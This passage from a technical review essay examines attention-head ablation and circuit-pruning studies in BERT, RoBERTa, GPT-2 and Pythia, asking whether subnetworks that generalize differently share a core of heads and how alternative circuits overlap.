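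Superadditivity is therefore poor evidence that later heads depend on earlier ones, because heads working in parallel can also produce it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these cases by analogy with logic gates. In an AND gate, a later component needs all of its inputs; in an OR gate, it needs only one; and in an ADDER, the inputs' contributions sum. The MNLI result resembles an OR gate, but the dependence Bhaskar and colleagues propose between core heads and heads outside the core is closer to an AND gate. The evidence for this dependence is the size of the drops on HANS and the core's failure to generalize alone.

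### QQP, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Five of the eight heads in the QQP core (2.3, 2.5, 4.0, 8.11 and 9.9) are also in the MNLI core. Two random sets of eight and nine heads out of 144 would share 0.5 heads on average. Many of the eight again attend between repeated words, and 4.0 and 2.5 again matter most. Removing 4.0 lowers accuracy on the adversarial PAWS-QQP pairs from 14.8% to 3.3%, and removing 2.5 lowers it to 9.9%. QQP accuracy never falls by more than a point. As in the MNLI model, removing some upper-layer heads improves accuracy slightly, by up to 2.3 points.

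RoBERTa's core has eleven heads, which also appear in its subnetworks from before it generalized. Removing any one of them lowers the score on subject-object swaps by at most 10 points, from the full model's 99.4%. Removing head 6.11 has the largest effect on any subcase, 19.3 points on prepositions. On Embed-Verb, removing any one of seven core heads lowers the score by 10 to 14 points, while removing a head outside the core lowers it by 0.8 points on average. RoBERTa may have more backup heads than BERT. Its predictions on swaps may also be so confident that removing one head reduces the confidence without changing the answers.

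GPT-2 small's subnetworks share twelve heads, and removing single heads has mixed effects. Removing head 1.0 or 4.9 lowers Embed-If accuracy from 47.4% to 34.5%, whereas removing head 5.5 raises it to 57.6%. These results fit Bhaskar and colleagues' suspicion that the model has also learned shallow rules for contradiction.

A matching subcase, clauses under "since", helps to interpret these changes. A sentence with "since" does entail the clause, so the correct answer is "entailment". For ten of the twelve heads, removal moves accuracy on "if" and "since" in opposite directions. Without head 5.5, for example, GPT-2 gains 10.2 points on "if" and loses 3.7 on "since". Most of these heads therefore seem to bias GPT-2 towards one answer for embedded clauses in general, and there is little sign that they help it tell "if" from "since". This does not explain all of GPT-2's behaviour. On a third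 subcase, where "entailment" is again correct, accuracy ranges from 66.3% to 97.8% across the heavily pruned subnetworks, yet removing any one of the shared heads from the full model changes accuracy by at most half a point.

### Whether the heads predate fine-tuning

Because the MNLI and QQP cores share heads, Bhaskar and colleagues suggested that BERT's heads already extract word overlap before fine-tuning, but they left the question open. The shared heads are good evidence that pre-training has some influence. The twelve heads in a layer have the same structure, so only their pre-trained weights distinguish head 0 of layer 4 from its neighbours when fine-tuning begins. Two separate fine-tuning runs would be unlikely to both settle on that head unless those weights already made it a likely choice. The weights could do this, however, even if the head did not fully compute word overlap before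 fine-tuning.

Some of the simpler patterns in the core come from pre-training, since Clark and colleagues found heads that attend to the previous word, the next word and the separator in BERT before any fine-tuning. Repeated-word heads also exist in pre-trained models. Balogh found three in GPT-2 small (0.1, 0.5 and 1.11) that passed the control that head 3.0 failed, and similar heads in two larger GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M. These heads are mostly in early layers. A GPT-2 with random weights has none, so training produces them.

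Yet the GPT-2 core includes head 3.0 but none of Balogh's three heads. Whether 3.0 detects repetition is disputed. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split the weight matrices of pre-trained GPT-2 small into small components and found one in head 3.0 that responds to repeated names and words. This component and one in head 5.5, also a core head, are among the strongest inputs to head 8.6, one of the heads that steer GPT-2 away from the repeated name in the task with Mary and John. The two findings can both be right, because a head that attends broadly to earlier text may still respond to repetition.

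So at least part of GPT-2's core has a role in pre-trained GPT-2, where later heads use its output. The evidence for BERT is less direct. Halevi and colleagues found heads in pre-trained BERT that pick out repeated words, but their examples are in the last layer, and the core's overlap heads are in lower layers. Taking the same measurements on heads 2.5 and 4.0 before fine-tuning would show whether those heads also have a role in pre-trained BERT.

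### Removing heads to make a model more robust

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude from the removal results that developers cannot make a model more robust by removing its heuristic heads. This is plainly right for the lower-layer heads. Their figures for the upper-layer heads are less discouraging, since removing head 10.10 gains 8.1 points on Embed-If and 5.3 on Embed-Verb and loses about 2 points each on MNLI and swaps. They do not report removing several upper-layer heads together.

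Removal has worked better against a different shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in some positive film reviews and another's in some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Planting names in about 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to mislead the model. Using path patching, they traced the effect mainly to three heads in the last two layers (11.2, 10.10 and 10.6), which attend to the name and directly push the output towards one label.

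Inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, but by only 6 points after the heads whose output most strongly favored a label were switched off. Switching off these heads changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. On negative reviews containing the "positive" actor, it raised accuracy from 31.6% to 61.8%, still below the 73.1% with the original names.

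The position of the heads probably explains much of the contrast. At most one layer follows a head in the last two layers, so removing it mainly removes its direct contribution to the predicted label. A head in layer 4 of BERT supplies information to seven further layers, and removing it can disrupt whatever they compute from that information. BERT's head 10.10, whose removal improves performance on embedded clauses, is also near the output.

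The shortcuts also differ. An actor's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model loses nothing useful by ignoring it. Shared words are relevant to entailment, and a model that could not match them would have trouble recognizing a swap. Eshuijs and colleagues also chose heads for their direct effect on the label, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues chose heads that survived every pruning run, which favours any head the model relies on, whether its effect is helpful or harmful. Because the two experiments differ in all these respects, they cannot show which difference matters most. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that later heads can compensate for removed ones and that models may process other kinds of shortcut differently.

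If generalization comes from heads that build on the core, strengthening those heads could be an alternative to removing any. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for heads that connect a word such as "who" with the gap it fills later in the sentence, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". They took pairs of sentences that differ only in one word ("who" or "that"), copied a head's output from one sentence's run into the other's, and measured how much the next-word prediction changed. A few heads in the early to middle layers accounted for most of the effect across seven constructions.

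Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of such heads in Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, and tested the model on HANS. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 53.5% with a factor of 1.2 and to 54.9% with 1.5, and fell to 51.6% with 0.8. The steady trend suggests a real effect, but it is small, and the model starts close to the 50% expected from guessing. They report only overall accuracy and don't compare the result with amplifying other heads, so the gain could come from the model answering "entailment" more or less often rather than from better use of grammar.

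## Rival subnetworks and alternative circuits, 2024 to 2026

Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) looked for rival solutions inside BERT but found shared heads. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) did find r rival subnetworks in a much smaller model. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, they trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. From one checkpoint they obtained a subnetwork that always chose the right verb on the generalization test and another that never did.

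### Two rules in one small transformer

Two rules turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into the question "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. They disagree on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The training data included such sentences only as text to copy, so every training example fitted both rules. A model that follows the linear rule scores 100% in-domain and 0% on the generalization test.

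The model had six layers of eight heads and learned to predict each next word. Over five seeds, its generalization accuracy averaged about 76% by the end of training, and, as with BERT, it rose well after in-domain accuracy had levelled off. Ahuja and colleagues pruned a checkpoint from step 15,000 of 300,000. They kept the weights frozen and switched off only attention heads, but gave the search three different goals:

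| Goal of the search | Generalization accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30% |
| Low loss on the training data | 23% |
| Low loss on 100 generalization examples | 100% |
| Low loss on the training data, high loss on 100 generalization examples | 0% |

The subnetwork that scored 0% on generalization still scored 100% in-domain. Searches on other checkpoints first found a subnetwork with 0% generalization accuracy at about step 6,000 and one with 100% at about step 9,000, when the full model scored only 5%. Both kinds could still be found for most of the rest of training. Ahuja and colleagues call this competition, but the losing subnetwork did not decay as the early neurons in Merrill and colleagues' parity network did.

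A search with such specific goals might create the behaviour it is meant to find. All three searches failed on networks with random weights, but changing the training data is a better control because a random network has learned nothing useful. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, tried 128 settings of the search, and never obtained a 0% subnetwork. They also never obtained a 100% subnetwork after adding examples that fit only the linear rule. The search therefore cannot produce either behaviour from just any trained model. These results also make it less likely that the 100% subnetwork merely moves the last auxiliary, which would give the correct answer for every sentence in the generalization test.

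Ahuja and colleagues show the surviving heads in a diagram but do not analyse how many the two subnetworks share, which is the most important information for a comparison with BERT. Even subnetworks with no heads in common would share MLP layers. In models with only one head per layer, the searches on average found neither subnetwork, although the full models generalized about as well as those with more heads. Separate subnetworks may therefore require spare heads.

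The results for BERT and the question model conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. Pruning on ordinary training data lowered generalization in both models. BERT's 70% subnetworks, which follow the heuristics almost everywhere, resemble the question model's 0% subnetwork, and both exist at the end of training. The BERT study has no counterpart to the 100% subnetwork, because Bhaskar and colleagues never searched for a set of heads that does well on HANS.

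The training differed too. Counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic make up under 0.2% of MNLI, while the examples that eliminated the linear subnetwork made up 9% of the question model's training data. By that standard MNLI is close to ambiguous, so BERT might also contain two solutions, though both could use heads already shaped by pre-training. Pre-training probably also helps BERT generalize at all. When Ahuja and colleagues trained their model from scratch as a classifier, the objective also used for MNLI, it did not reliably learn the hierarchical rule.

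### Competition for the same heads

Two strategies can also compete while sharing parts. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character to label. One of the first two was always the same character as the third, in different handwriting, and each character kept its label throughout training. The model could therefore copy the matching character's label, or memorize the labels of all 12,800 characters and use that memory to choose between the two labels shown.

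Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels to tell these strategies apart. A model that copies gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the old one. Copying dominated early in training. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and memory eventually dominated.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, those from after the initial phase of training behaved as before. The first-layer heads did change, from attending to the previous position to attending to their own. Freezing the first layer at any point also stopped the model's behaviour from changing. So the strategies relied on the same second-layer heads but competed for the first-layer ones, which Singh and colleagues call "coopetition". They argue that copying appeared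 quickly only because the slower memory strategy was helping to build the second-layer heads.

Sharing heads therefore rules out competition between *disjoint* subnetworks, the hypothesis Bhaskar and colleagues tested, but not competition over what the shared heads do. BERT's nine core heads survive pruning both before and after the model generalizes, so they stay useful, but their function could have changed in between, as it did for the first-layer heads in the smaller model. The same kind of weight swap could test this in BERT, by giving the final model the nine heads' earlier weights and measuring its HANS accuracy.

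Heads can also stay important when the training task changes. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used the Princeton pruning method to study this in Pythia 160M, a language model with 144 heads. They first trained the model for 500 steps on strings of 64 kinds of bracket, in which every bracket must close but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}", and then for 10,000 steps on English web text.

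After the bracket stage, Hu and colleagues pruned the model to half its heads, and after the English stage they again kept only those heads. The selected heads predicted English and distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the discarded half or random sets of the same size, but not as well as the full model. Performance dropped more on word forms than on syntax and meaning, so the discarded heads seem to matter more for word forms.

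This result resembles the heuristic core account, in which a model keeps its early heads and adds others. But a model learns structure from brackets, so the early heads it keeps using need not compute shallow features. Neither this result nor the heuristic core work shows that the heads do the same job at both stages.

### Two circuits with 4.1% of their edges in common

In all of these pruning experiments, the search could choose the same heads again. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, penalized such reuse in GPT-2 small. They pruned edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. The model has about 32,500 edges, so they allow a much finer selection than whole heads. The task was again to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Each circuit, a set of edges, had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one with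 every other edge set to zero.

The search learns a number lₑ for each edge *e*, and the sigmoid σ(lₑ) rises towards 1 as the edge becomes more likely to stay. Once a first circuit *R* is known, the next search adds a multiple of

(1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(lₑ)

to its loss, where |E| is the total number of edges. Every edge taken from *R* now has a cost, so the search reuses one only if it helps enough.

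The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, or 4.1%. On the other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random seeds found circuits for the Mary and John task with an overlap of 18.5%. Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, half as many as the circuits did.

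They then repeated the search 20 times. Only 20 edges appeared in all the circuits found without the penalty, and only 11 in all those found with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. Yet even 11 is far more than chance would predict, the test Bhaskar and colleagues applied to the nine heads, since 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges. With the penalty, the count fell to 11 at the sixteenth circuit and stayed there. Those 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, achieved 86.7%.

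Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they excluded all three edges from the search, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the task by the order of the names, and each resulting circuit handles only one of the two sentence patterns.

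The paper also gives a theorem as a reason to expect many circuits, though its experiments are better evidence. The number of ways to choose *s* edges from *E* is the binomial coefficient C(E, s), which is enormous. If this number exceeds the number of distinguishable outputs, two different choices must produce nearly the same output. Counting shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and the proof separately assumes that they agree with the full model. The number of distinguishable outputs also grows exponentially with the number of test sentences, so the condition fails for a large enough test set.

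### What this means for the nine heads

Some of the overlap among BERT's subnetworks may come from the search's objective. Chen and colleagues tested a related method, Edge Pruning, on the Mary and John task. Every pair of circuits shared at least 34% of their edges when the method had to match GPT-2's whole output distribution, but the lowest overlap was 6.4% when it only had to favour the right answer. The BERT search also matched the full model's output distribution, so it may have favoured the same components each time. The effect is probably weaker for BERT, because its output on MNLI has only three labels, whereas GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

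In the BERT removal results, the model loses 2.9 points on MNLI when core heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 are switched off, which still counts as a match under the 3-point margin. The nine core heads are therefore common to the subnetworks the search found, but not all of them are necessary for good MNLI performance. The model keeps almost all its other components in this test, so the result does not show that a 50% subnetwork could match without those three heads. A search with an overlap penalty might well find sparse alternatives.

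The evidence is stronger for generalization. Without those three heads, the full model gets almost every subject-object swap wrong, and this result does not depend on which components a pruning search selects. Chen and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that BERT needs the core for ordinary data much more than the claim that it needs the lower-layer core heads for swaps.

Two circuits can run through many of the same components along different connections. The two GPT-2 circuits with 4.1% of their edges in common share 64.2% of their components, although random selection would already give an overlap of about 54% because each circuit keeps about 70% of all components. Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads and left all connections between the remaining ones intact, so their method cannot show whether two subnetworks connect the nine heads in the same way.

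Chen and colleagues evaluated their circuits on sentences from the task itself. Two circuits that both score 100% on those sentences could still behave differently on unusual ones, as BERT's subnetworks do on HANS.

### A shared core across inputs

Circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Jingcheng Niu is also an author of *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the answer is "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran the circuit search three times for each of the five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

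In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. To test whether this small difference meant that the model copies rare and common words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges unique to one condition to the edges common to all five. Across the models, the added edges raised accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own, so they seem to help with copying in general. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to use separate mechanisms for two cues, which makes the negative result more convincing.

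How much of a core remains depends on how strictly one defines it. Edges present in all five conditions recover 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges present in at least three conditions recover nearly all of it in every model above 70 million parameters. The search may therefore find different paths through the same mechanism, so a shrinking set of edges common to every circuit, such as the one Chen and colleagues found, is weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

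The heads involved are more stable than the edges. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the sequence to the word to be copied belong to the strict core. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the strict core after restoring every outgoing connection of its components, which is closer to how head pruning works. Accuracy rose by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. A core of heads can thus be nearly sufficient even when the edges common to every circuit are not, which may explain why such a core appears so readily in BERT.

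The comparison with BERT is limited, though, because the Pythia circuits behave alike on all the inputs tested, while BERT's 50% subnetworks differ widely on HANS. The heads that the BERT subnetworks do not share clearly affect performance there.

### Replication and larger models

None of these studies repeats the BERT experiment. Hu and colleagues used the most similar method, but they asked whether heads stay important from one kind of training to another. Ahuja and colleagues, whose subject is closest, consider Bhaskar and colleagues' finding of subnetworks that generalize differently consistent with theirs, but they did not test for a common core. The evidence that the core extends beyond BERT therefore still comes mainly from Bhaskar and colleagues' work on RoBERTa and GPT-2.

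The models are also small, with 18 million parameters in the question experiment and at most 1.4 billion in the circuit studies. The Pythia results suggest that larger models have more alternative routes, so fewer components may appear in every subnetwork even if the computation stays the same.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B by Dutta and colleagues, which found that attention heads selected for one part of a reasoning task were enough to keep over 90% accuracy on its other parts. The study also found several parallel pathways writing the answer at once. It did not compare subnetworks that generalize differently, so it does not show whether such subnetworks would share a core in a model of this size.
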